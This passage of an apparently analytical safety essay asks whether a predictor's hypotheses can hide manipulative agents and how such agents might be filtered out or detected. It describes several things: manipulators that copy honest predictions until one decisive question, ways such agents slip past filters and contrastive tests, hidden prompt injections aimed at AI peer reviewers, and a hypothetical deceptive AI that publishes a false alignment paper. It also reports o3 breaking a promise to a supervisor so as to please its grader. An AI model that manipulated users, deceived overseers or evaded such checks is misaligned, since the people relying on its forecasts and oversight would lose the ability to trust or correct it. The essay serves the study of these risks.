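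An honest hypothesis that only approximates the person can gradually drop out of the set. Suppose a manipulator predicts the person a hundredth of a bit per answer better than the best honest hypothesis does. After 2,000 answers it has gained 20 bits, which is enough to remove the honest hypothesis even if α is one in a million. The remaining manipulators can then agree on a false answer, and the program will not ask the person. Hubinger raised a similar worry about manipulators that wait until the honest hypothesis is gone and then all deviate together. Cohen replied that a low enough α prevents this. He is right if the true hypothesis is in the class, because a manipulator can't drive it out by copying its predictions, but his reply doesn't cover approximations.

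Someone outside the predictor could speed this up. A commenter on the *Prospectus* imagines a deal between a person in the world and an agent inside a hypothesis, each of whom can work out what the other will do. The person publishes a particular string of bits, the agent predicts it, and the agent later manipulates the predictor in the person's favour. An honest hypothesis that didn't model the deal would lose one bit of weight for every random-looking bit the person published.

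Running 100 hypotheses also takes about 100 times as much computation as running one. Training a neural network normally produces a single model, and the *Prospectus* doubts that repeating the training would help much. If the training method tends to produce manipulators, most of the runs may produce them.

According to the *Prospectus*, the decisive objection is that manipulators can influence when the program asks. They might make a self-driving car stop to ask its owner a question while it is avoiding a crash. A manipulator can lose little by doing this. If an honest hypothesis is certain of an answer and a manipulator gives that answer a 90% probability, the program has a 10% chance of asking, and the manipulator loses only 0.15 bits if the program asks. Choosing when the program asks gives much less power than choosing the answer, so the objection seems too strong for work that can wait,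 but it is serious for decisions that have to be made in seconds. Kosoy's sketch assumes that asking is never dangerous, though she says this assumption is open to question. The safety check that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 allows for the danger of not answering, but a dominant manipulator could distort its estimate of that danger too.

In the sealed room, the honest hypothesis predicts "no" with certainty and the manipulator predicts "yes" with certainty, so the program always asks the person and would have to wait a year for the answer. The users never see a false forecast, but they also get no forecast in time to use it. If the person were instead about to recommend switching the machine on and the manipulator wanted it off, the manipulator could keep it off for a year just by disagreeing.

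## Does accuracy on human data require agents that reason about the predictor?

Removing every hypothesis in which people think about the systems that predict them can make a predictor less accurate, because people do think about such systems and some act on what they think. How much accuracy is lost depends on how they act. Some reactions to a forecast have no pattern that any hypothesis could use to improve its predictions, some follow a simple rule, and some are hard to predict without a model of what the person expects the predictor to do.

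### People who respond to predictors

Traders in prediction markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a contract serves as a published forecast. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) changed prices at random in 817 markets and recorded them hourly. The effects had partly faded after 60 days but were still visible. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to move. The experiment shows that a published number can affect later numbers for weeks. It doesn't show that traders reasoned about who had moved the price, since some may have taken the new price as information and others may not have traded at all.

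The trading firm Keyrock reported that traders also put published odds from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi into their own models, according to DL News' *Prediction markets act as leading indicators for macro risk, new report says*.

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) models how AI forecasts might affect prices. If an AI system can already infer a firm's likely sales from public reports, a private clue from a supplier changes its forecast less. Investors then trade less on the clue, and the price reveals less of it. In the paper's competitive market, the precision with which prices reveal new private information falls from 2.47 before advanced AI to 2.26 when investors first use it, and to 2.07 after they retrain. These results come from a model rather than a real market, but they suggest that a predictor trained on prices may be learning from data that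 earlier predictors have changed.

Some authors write with AI readers in mind. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that a July 2025 search of public preprints for telltale phrases found 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The true number was probably higher, because the search would miss instructions that used other words. The instructions consistently favoured the manuscripts' authors, so the paper rejects the defence that they were meant to catch reviewers who improperly used AI.

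An author can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers rewrote papers without changing their scientific content, and AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. In other experiments, researchers repeatedly revised a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. The hidden instructions target a system that reads the manuscript, not one that trains on it. But the manuscripts containing them were public, so a predictor trained on public text may have to predict them.

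Other people repeat what AI systems write, perhaps without noticing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence of AI-generated content in parliamentary speeches, song lyrics, film scripts and spoken language. To predict these people accurately, a hypothesis may need access to what the systems wrote, but it doesn't need to include agents that make plans about a predictor.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

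In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will probably default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. To allow for this, they score a model by its *performative risk*, which is its expected loss on the data that result from using it.

They distinguish two goals. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that result from using it. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that result from using that model.

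The depositors from the earlier example show the difference. They run on a bank with probability 0.1 + 0.6p when the published forecast is p.

| Published forecast of a run | Actual probability | Expected log-loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 16% | 0.66 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.81 |
| 40% | 34% | 0.94 |

Only the 25% forecast is correct, and it is the stable one. If the predictor first publishes 10% and then always publishes the frequency it has just observed, its forecasts rise to 16%, then 19.6%, and approach 25%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss function is well behaved and people don't react too strongly to changes in the model.

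The forecast of 5% is wrong by eight percentage points, yet it has a lower loss, because a low forecast prevents some runs and makes the outcome easier to predict. A predictor that chose 5% for this reason would be steering the depositors. Users who want honest forecasts don't want the predictor to lower its loss this way, so the reduction of almost 0.2 bits per bank shouldn't count against a restriction.

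Economists have long worried that no correct forecast might exist. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts defeat themselves. Later economists replied that some forecast matches its own result as long as people's response changes continuously with the forecast (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves without the continuity condition that an efficient algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts if it may choose at random among several. Calibrated means roughly that events with a forecast of 30% happen 30% of the time.

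One such algorithm records its past errors, gives more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts, and searches for a forecast at which the weighted errors cancel out. For ten tests of bias after a million rounds, the theorem limits the average error on each test to about 0.014, with 99% probability. The algorithm has no model of why people react as they do, so calibration alone doesn't require hypotheses about agents who reason about the predictor.

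But calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy. Perdomo gives an example in which the event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A predictor that switches randomly between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes and have a squared error of about 0.25. Publishing 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01, again by steering the outcome. A calibrated forecast of what one person will type may also leave out most of what someone could know about that person.

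### A contrarian and a reader who repeats

Suppose a woman reads the forecast for each of her key presses and then presses whichever of the two keys has the lower forecast probability, or either key if the forecast is 50-50. Like the program that always outputs the less likely bit, she makes any deterministic forecaster (one whose forecast depends only on the past) lose at least one bit per press. Always forecasting 50% loses exactly one bit per press. A hypothesis class that contains only a fair coin therefore does as well against her as any other, so excluding the contrarian does not increase the loss.

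Real people sometimes behave a little like this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that traffic predictions can make themselves wrong, presumably because drivers who expect a jam take another road.

The exclusion is harmless to accuracy only for the forecast that the contrarian reads. A second forecaster that sees the published number before making a private forecast can predict the contrarian's press with certainty whenever the published forecast favours one key. If its hypothesis class couldn't refer to the published number, it could needlessly lose up to one bit per press.

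Now suppose that each morning an AI system publishes one of two words, chosen by a fair random draw. A reader uses that word during the day with probability 0.9 and the other word with probability 0.1. To a class of hypotheses that cannot refer to the published word, the reader's choices look like coin tosses, so the predictor loses one bit per day. A hypothesis that can refer to it loses

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

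The restriction increases the predictor's loss by 0.53 bits per day indefinitely. If the rule "repeat the published word nine times in ten" takes 50 bits to write down, the bits it saves exceed its length after about 95 days.

The random draw matters because, if the system chose its words by a fixed rule, a hypothesis could include a copy of that rule and work out the published word. The restriction would then add to the loss only once, by the rule's description length, however long the data run on. Meulemans and colleagues analyse a related reduction in description length for agents whose own decision rule resembles that of others around them. Suppose describing the agent and its surroundings separately takes 1,000 bits each, but describing them together takes only 1,010 because both contain the same rule. The upper bound on total loss is then 990 bits lower for an agent that can use the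 joint description. Meulemans and colleagues warn that this compares two upper bounds, so the actual loss may differ by much less.

### Letting hypotheses read past outputs

The example of the repeating reader suggests a compromise. Hypotheses could take a record of everything the predictor has published as input, like any other data, but could not include reasoning about how anyone will use its next forecast. A hypothesis about the reader would copy the latest word from the record and have a loss of 0.47 bits, so this restriction would not reduce accuracy in her case.

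*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies something very similar. The researchers train a model on people's characteristics, an earlier model's predictions about them, and the outcomes that followed. A model trained without the earlier predictions goes wrong when a new predictor replaces the old one. In the paper's simplest case, the outcome depends partly on the prediction, with strength α. If d² is the average squared difference between the old and new predictions, the extra squared error is α²d². With α = 0.6 and predictions that differ by ten percentage points, the model trained without the earlier predictions is off by six points.

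Recording the predictions is not always enough to identify their effect. Suppose an old predictor always published forecasts giving a high chance of a run to banks with weak accounts and a low chance to the rest. Depositors then ran more often on the banks with weak accounts. We cannot tell from the data whether they were reacting to the accounts or to the forecasts, because the two always went together. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that separating the two effects in such cases requires further assumptions.

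They give three conditions that make it possible. The old predictor may have added random noise to its outputs, so that similar banks received different forecasts. Its outputs may have jumped at a threshold, so that almost identical banks on either side received different forecasts. Or it may have been more complicated than the real relationship between accounts and runs, which leaves a distinctive pattern in the forecasts. The last two conditions also require the forecast's effect to add to the effects of everything else without changing them.

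The experiments used census data for the characteristics of real people and simulated how predictions affected outcomes. Under each of the three conditions, a model given the old predictions as input generalized well to a new predictor. When none of the conditions held, including the old predictions made the model worse.

With suitable records, a hypothesis about depositors needs only the curve 0.1 + 0.6p. Ordinary code outside the hypotheses can treat publication as an intervention and find the forecast that matches the depositors' response. No hypothesis has to contain the predictor, as it would with a reflective oracle, and no agent inside a hypothesis has to consider what the users will do. Some response curves match the forecast at several points, so the designers would need a rule for choosing among them. They should be able to read that rule, which is a considerable advantage over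 having a hypothesis determine the choice.

### What the record leaves out

Much of what people read from AI systems is never made public. An author who revises a paper after an AI reviewer's comments usually publishes the final version without the comments or earlier drafts. If developers kept those exchanges and trained on them, the revisions would be easier to predict. Without those exchanges, a hypothesis has to include a guess about what the reviewer wrote, based on what the author changed.

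A larger gap is that people can act before the predictor publishes anything. Someone can hide instructions in a manuscript because they expect a certain reader, without responding to any past output. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* treats adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input to get a different outcome, as a form of performative prediction.

A 2026 survey describes the usual case as a loop in which developers train a model, use it, and find that the data have changed. An author who writes in anticipation of the model changes the data before the loop begins.

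A hypothesis can still predict some of this without representing what the author expects. It could encode that some kinds of manuscript occasionally contain a particular kind of hidden sentence. This works less well for tricks that aren't already in the data. To predict a new trick, a hypothesis probably has to represent an author who thinks about what AI readers do, and the compromise was meant to exclude that kind of reasoning.

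Excluding hypotheses whose agents reason about the predictor may reduce average accuracy very little. Suppose one text in a hundred has an author with AI readers in mind, and a hypothesis that represents this saves a hundredth of a bit per word on those texts. The average saving over all texts is 0.0001 bits per word, which users would hardly notice. But it adds up to 20 bits after 200,000 words, and to 100 million bits after a trillion. Lowering the prior weight of such hypotheses would therefore do little, because updating on the data would soon raise it again. Designers who wanted to keep them out would have to ban them altogether, perhaps without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

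Removing the planted texts from the training data would avoid some of the problem. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has selected the observations to mislead the predictor, and planted text could violate this condition. But users may want the predictor to recognise such texts, and it would be worse at this if it had never seen any.

A new use for the predictor causes another kind of loss. If people learn that its forecasts will now decide who gets a loan, they may change their behavior at once, before the record contains any such cases. A hypothesis that models people's motives could predict the change, while one that uses only past outputs can't predict it until the record includes examples. If the second hypothesis loses an extra half bit on each of the first 50 cases, it loses 25 extra bits in total. Unlike the loss from the repeating reader, this loss ends once the record contains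 enough cases.

Historical data may not show which sort of hypothesis the predictor has learned. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a model's own predictions have never influenced its training data, so training doesn't favor taking their effects into account. Training doesn't favor ignoring them either, because the data contain no case in which the model's predictions should have had an effect and didn't. A restriction against reasoning about the next forecast might therefore leave accuracy unchanged in training and reduce it only after people start using the predictor.

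### Forecasting an AI that writes for the predictor

The hardest case for any such restriction can arise without any flaw in the predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a hypothetical in which users ask an accurate predictor for a paper, published a year from now, that fully solves the problem of aligning AI systems with human aims. They hope to read what human researchers would write. But the predictor has to account for every way such a paper could appear, including the possibility that a deceptive AI system will exist by then and publish a false solution.

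That system might know that people had earlier used predictors to look ahead. It could then write a paper to manipulate those earlier users, who would see it in a forecast before it was published. Even a rough guess at what such a system would write could be dangerous. The system wouldn't have to exist already, as long as the predictor accounts for the possibility that one might.

Suppose the predictor gives human researchers a 1 in 10,000 chance of publishing a full solution within the year, and gives a deceptive system a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing a convincing false one. If the users ask the predictor to assume that one of these papers appears, there is a 91% chance that the deceptive system wrote it. Asking for an ordinary paper would carry far less risk, because people write ordinary papers all the time. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares this to chess. In 1990 an exceptionally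 strong game was probably played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer.

The deceptive system is an agent in the data that also targets the predictor, because it writes the text to influence the predictor's users. The forecast is not distorted, and the hypothesis that contains the system may be the most accurate one in the class. Adversaria's false answer about the sealed room is exposed when the person comes out, but this forecast could come true and the users could still have been manipulated by reading it.

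A restriction that removed this agent would make the predictor less accurate about any future in which such systems publish. With the figures above, it would lower the probability that a paper of this kind appears from 11 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, which adds about 3.5 bits of log loss if one does appear. The increase in loss on the paper's wording could be much larger. But the users wanted to know what people would write, so they might gladly give up accuracy about what a deceptive system would write.

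Developers could train the predictor only on text by humans, in the hope that it learns never to predict the output of an AI system. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that this probably would not be enough, because a sufficiently capable system could persuade people to write what it wants. A more promising approach is for users to request only work that people could plausibly produce, which gives the predictor less reason to expect an AI author. This limits what users can learn from the predictor, and it stops helping once deceptive systems are also a likely source of ordinary work.

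### How to measure the cost

None of these studies measures how much accuracy a predictor would lose if its hypotheses could use past outputs as input but could not model how the next one would be used. An experiment could estimate this by training three predictors on the same human data and testing them on what the same people did later. The first would be given no published outputs, the second would be given the record of past outputs, and the third would be given that record and a description of who would read each output and what they would do with it.

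The improvement from adding the record would measure the kind of loss found in the repeating-reader example. Any further improvement from adding the description would measure how much knowing about a forecast's use helps. Both should be in bits per symbol.

The experimenters would have to vary the forecasts at random, for the reason Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give. They should also withhold some forecasts. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't cover the case in which nobody uses a model, so it cannot define the effect of using a model rather than none. The experimenters should also vary what they tell people about how the forecasts will be used, for example by telling half of them that a forecast will decide a payment. The experiment of Rasooly and Rozzi suggests that random changes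 on this scale are practical, at least in markets.

Small differences in loss between two predictors would take a lot of data to detect. If the difference has a standard deviation of about one bit per symbol, detecting an average gap of 0.001 bits at two standard errors takes about four million independent symbols, and a gap of 0.0001 bits takes 400 million. Neighbouring symbols in a text are not independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

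A gap near zero could mean either that knowing how people will use a forecast doesn't help, or that the predictor without the description had already worked out the use. The average could also hide a large loss on the few texts written with AI readers in mind, so the experimenters should score those texts separately. The manuscripts with hidden instructions would make a good first test because researchers have already identified them.

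## Can the two kinds of agent be told apart inside a hypothesis?

Restricting the hypotheses requires a rule for sorting them. That rule could be based on a program's text, its past predictions, the predictions it would make if people used them differently, or its internal workings.

### Reading the program

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioural property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.

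If we had a perfect test for manipulative hypotheses, we could use it to determine whether any program, Q, ever finishes. We would modify an honest hypothesis so that it runs Q in the background while predicting honestly, and hands the forecast to a manipulator if Q finishes. The modified hypothesis would manipulate only if Q finishes, so we could find out whether Q finishes by testing it. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every Q, so no program can be a perfect test.

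The theorem rules out only a test that is right about every program, and programmers routinely work around it. The type checkers in many programming languages reject any program they can't show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run correctly. Designers could filter hypotheses in the same conservative way, for example by admitting only those that come with a checkable proof of harmlessness. They could also restrict the class to programs with a fixed amount of memory. Such a program has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, though there are usually far too many to do so in practice.

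A conservative filter will reject many honest hypotheses, but this may not matter much. The filter only has to admit one accurate hypothesis that isn't much longer than the best one, because the extra length adds only a fixed amount to the upper bound on total log-loss.

It is harder to say what the proof should prove. Proving that the program never receives information about the people who use the forecast would not rule out the civilisation in Adversaria, which works out who the users are by simulating them. An honest hypothesis that simulates the Earth also contains the users, so the checker would have to establish that no simulated agent's thoughts about them affect the output. But the thoughts of the author who writes for AI readers rightly affect the output, so an honest hypothesis that includes this author would fail the test.

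A filter that misses some manipulators still helps, though less than its success rate suggests. Removing 99% of their combined weight lowers it by only 6.6 bits. If they started ten bits ahead of the honest hypotheses, they would still have 91% of the weight in the forecast. A second filter might add little, because the manipulators that passed the first would be the well-disguised ones.

### Why the record doesn't help

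Any test of past predictions gives the same result for an honest hypothesis and for a manipulator that has copied it so far. Ordinary machine learning has the same problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both behaviours earn the same score as long as the coin stays there.

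### Changed use as an experiment

The criterion of changed use suggests a test that varies what the system believes about how people will use its output. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, have run the nearest practical version of this test. They measured *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a language model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is an automated process that scores the model's outputs.

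The simplest design would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that this is unreliable because the model may not believe the statement, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. In one transcript, a model identified the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with the company's leadership.

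The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further. They generated about 4,600 documents, about ten million tokens, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing, and a matching set in which users or developers prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on both sets and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

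The researchers added the opposing preference because earlier trials, with only one preference in the documents, didn't show whom a model was trying to please. In those trials, they had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law preferred a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. When the grader and the leadership want opposite things, the model has to choose between them.

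The main test used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
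|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late version also sided with the grader more often than the early one on neutral choices of coding style, while results for conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three models, one each to please the user, the grader and the leadership, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this error to that model's training, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to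 cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in one family of models, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

These experiments tested trained models, not hypotheses within a posterior. A network produces one output, and nobody knows whether that output comes from anything like a weighted set of hypotheses. A model that pleases its grader also may not have any plan to influence the people who read its answers. Still, the results show that researchers can change a system's beliefs about what happens to its output, hold most other things fixed, and detect a difference that isn't visible in its ordinary behaviour.

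A test for predictors could use the contrastive design with two copies of a predictor. One copy would learn that officials act on forecasts about bridges but never read forecasts about dams, and the other would learn the reverse. The questions should concern events that have already happened but are missing from the data, so that nobody's reaction to a forecast could change the answer. An honest predictor would then give nearly the same forecasts in both copies. If a manipulative hypothesis has the same weight w in both, changing its predictions can move the forecast by at most w. A manipulator with 0.1% of the weight would be almost undetectable but also almost harmless, while one with 90% could move the forecast by up to 90 percentage points.

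A changed forecast would be good evidence of manipulation, but an unchanged one would be only weak evidence of honesty. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs during a task, so a null result may only mean that the training didn't work. They also worry that more capable models will notice the change to their beliefs and hide their reaction. A manipulator that waits for one decisive question has no reason to distort forecasts about bridges, so the testers would have to ask the decisive question. Even then, a manipulator that suspected a test could answer "yes" in both copies. A false answer in a forecast that will be filed unread has no downside for the manipulator until somebody checks it.

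### Whether acting leaves a mark on prediction

If systems that act always predicted worse, accuracy could help sort the hypotheses. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found such a trade-off in language models. They compared base models, which learn only to predict text, with versions further trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The RLHF versions predicted text worse on all nine collections tested, including chats with AI assistants. They still did worse after both kinds of model had trained further on the same collections.

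Li and colleagues suggest that an agent has to be able to predict its own future actions, whereas a predictor has to preserve uncertainty about what comes next. When they sampled 100 answers to each question from an RLHF model, on average a quarter of the answers shared a passage about a sentence long. They argue that any system of fixed capacity must give up some predictive accuracy to act well, but their evidence comes only from a few RLHF models.

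The result offers little protection from a patient manipulator. An RLHF model acts with every token, so its predictions suffer throughout, but the manipulator in the sealed room acts on one bit and predicts honestly until then. Another finding from the same study suggests that a model can represent an actor without being one. The base model's internal values predicted the RLHF model's upcoming tokens better than the RLHF model's values predicted the base model's. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that a weather emulator can model the world with no planner inside it. A model of people can't leave the planner out so easily, because planning is part of what it has to predict.

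### Looking inside the network

Even if a planner is always present, researchers might be able to tell whose beliefs and aims it is using. In *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), the agents were two simple random machines with a few hidden states, and each machine's output was the other's input. A small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) learned to predict the combined sequence. It stored its estimate of each machine's state in a separate part of its internal values, where a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to those values, could read it almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced the estimate for one machine with one from a different sequence, and the forecast moved about 98% of the way to the correct forecast for the new estimate.

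Separate estimates for five machines of the kind tested need 40 dimensions, compared with 59,048 for a joint estimate. This saving is a reason to expect a predictor to represent agents separately even if nobody designs it to.

Two results from Ehrlich and colleagues make this less useful for finding manipulators. The researchers prove that any joint sequence can be described as the output of agents responding to one another, so separate components don't show that the data came from separate agents. When they hid one machine's outputs, the exact estimate became entangled and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. A manipulator's deliberations never appear in the record, so its state may also be hard to separate from that of the person it imitates.

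Language models trained on ordinary text show a similar mixture. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that a probe always identified which of two unstated purposes lay behind a message, while a method based on word counts did no better than chance. According to *Mechanist* (2026), learning to predict text during pretraining is enough to produce components that help separate facts about the world from people's beliefs. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that models of images and text represent different perspectives in distinct but partly overlapping ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which the representation of a character's belief shifted when the wording changed in ways that shouldn't matter. A filter that relied on such a representation could therefore fail when the wording changed.

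*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how models keep a belief apart from a fact. When told that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, a capable model answers "blue" about Anna and "red" about the cup. The part of the internal values that controlled the answer about Anna also controlled the answer about the cup, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect. A separate component, active when the question is asked, selected which colour to report. Changing this selector alone flipped the answer from the real colour to the believed one, or back, every time.

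These experiments used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and short sentences about coloured objects. If larger predictors work similarly, the selector would be a natural place to look for manipulation, since it determines whether a value counts as someone's opinion or as the answer. But a manipulator could also supply a false value for reality without changing the selector.

### The shared-machinery argument

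A hypothesis about people already contains a planner, and a hypothesis about a manipulator could reuse it, changing only the person's aim and their beliefs about their situation. The aim would become "get the machine switched on", and the belief "I am typing in a sealed room" would become "what I type becomes a forecast that people will act on".

The change might be short to describe. Suppose the hypothesis already lists 1,000 possible aims, because people differ, and 1,000 possible situations. Choosing a different entry from each list takes about 20 bits, which barely meets the margin that a restriction needs, and common aims and situations would take fewer. If this is right, both kinds of agent have the same machinery, so a filter would have to examine their aims and beliefs to tell them apart.

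Experiments in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) support the premise that aims are easy to swap. The paper studied a model that writes programs in several steps, and found 122 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) whose output encodes the next step. When the researchers copied this output into a program in another language, the rest of the network carried out the copied step in up to 96% of cases, using code suited to the new language. These were the model's own small goals in coding tasks, not the aims of a person it was predicting.

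Sen Sharma and colleagues also found a difficulty in monitoring or removing such a component. Cutting the 122 heads off from the task description left the model's performance largely intact, apparently because other heads took over their function. Performance fell sharply only when the researchers cut off 250 heads.

Evidence also suggests that models use the same representations for characters and for themselves. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted patterns for 171 emotions from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about fictional characters. Adding these patterns to descriptions of activities changed which activities the model preferred. The model represented the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, but it used the same two sets of representations for any pair of characters,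 and neither set was specific to the AI assistant. This fits the argument, though emotions are very different from plans to influence a forecast.

### The cost of knowing about the predictor

The best reply is that the new belief takes many bits to specify. A manipulator has to know that a predictor exists, that its own words become the forecast, who reads the forecast, and what those readers will do. A merchant writing letters in 1850 has no concept of computers, so a hypothesis about him would have to add the whole idea, which could take hundreds of bits.

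A well-read person today needs much less information. Given a hint that they are inside a predictor, they could work out a good deal from what they already know. That reasoning takes computation but adds nothing to the description length. Someone who already writes for AI readers may not even need the hint. The protection therefore depends on the data, and it is weakest for predictor-aware agents, the ones it is most important to model for accurate prediction.

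The false belief also affects how well the hypothesis fits the record. Someone who thinks they are inside a predictor will probably type differently from someone who thinks they are in a room. If this difference worsens the manipulative hypothesis's predictions by a thousandth of a bit per character, it loses 100 bits over a record of 100,000 characters. The hypothesis could avoid this loss by changing the person's aim and belief only at the decisive question. Specifying one moment in a million takes 20 more bits, or fewer if a short rule identifies the moment. With the 20 bits for the aim and belief, the manipulative hypothesis would be 40 bits longer than the honest one, which is a comfortable margin. So the reply works fairly well for people who know nothing about predictors, but for those who do, the outcome depends on lengths that nobody has measured.

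### What would decide between them

Researchers could try to measure the distance directly by training a predictor on people's writing and searching for the shortest change that turns its model of a person into a manipulator. The changed predictor would have to predict the past record as well as before, but answer a decisive question to suit an aim the researchers had chosen. They would repeat the search on a second predictor, trained on text with every mention of AI systems and forecasts removed.

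If changes of 20 bits or fewer worked in both predictors, the shared-machinery argument would be right, and a rule that sorts hypotheses by their structure would be unlikely to work. If such changes worked only in the first predictor, ignorance about predictors would protect the second, but would also make it less accurate on people who know about them. If every change took hundreds of bits despite a thorough search, description length would already exclude manipulators made this way, though not those that start from another universe.

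Such a search can only prove that the distance is short, because failing to find a short change doesn't show that none exists. Existing experiments leave a very wide range of possible distances. Højmark and colleagues used ten million tokens to instil a preference that one sentence could state. Steele and colleagues made swaps that involved as few as eight dimensions. At four bits per dimension, eight dimensions would take 32 bits if a hypothesis could refer to them without describing them. In a network with 4,000 internal values per token, writing out the eight directions would take 32,000 numbers.
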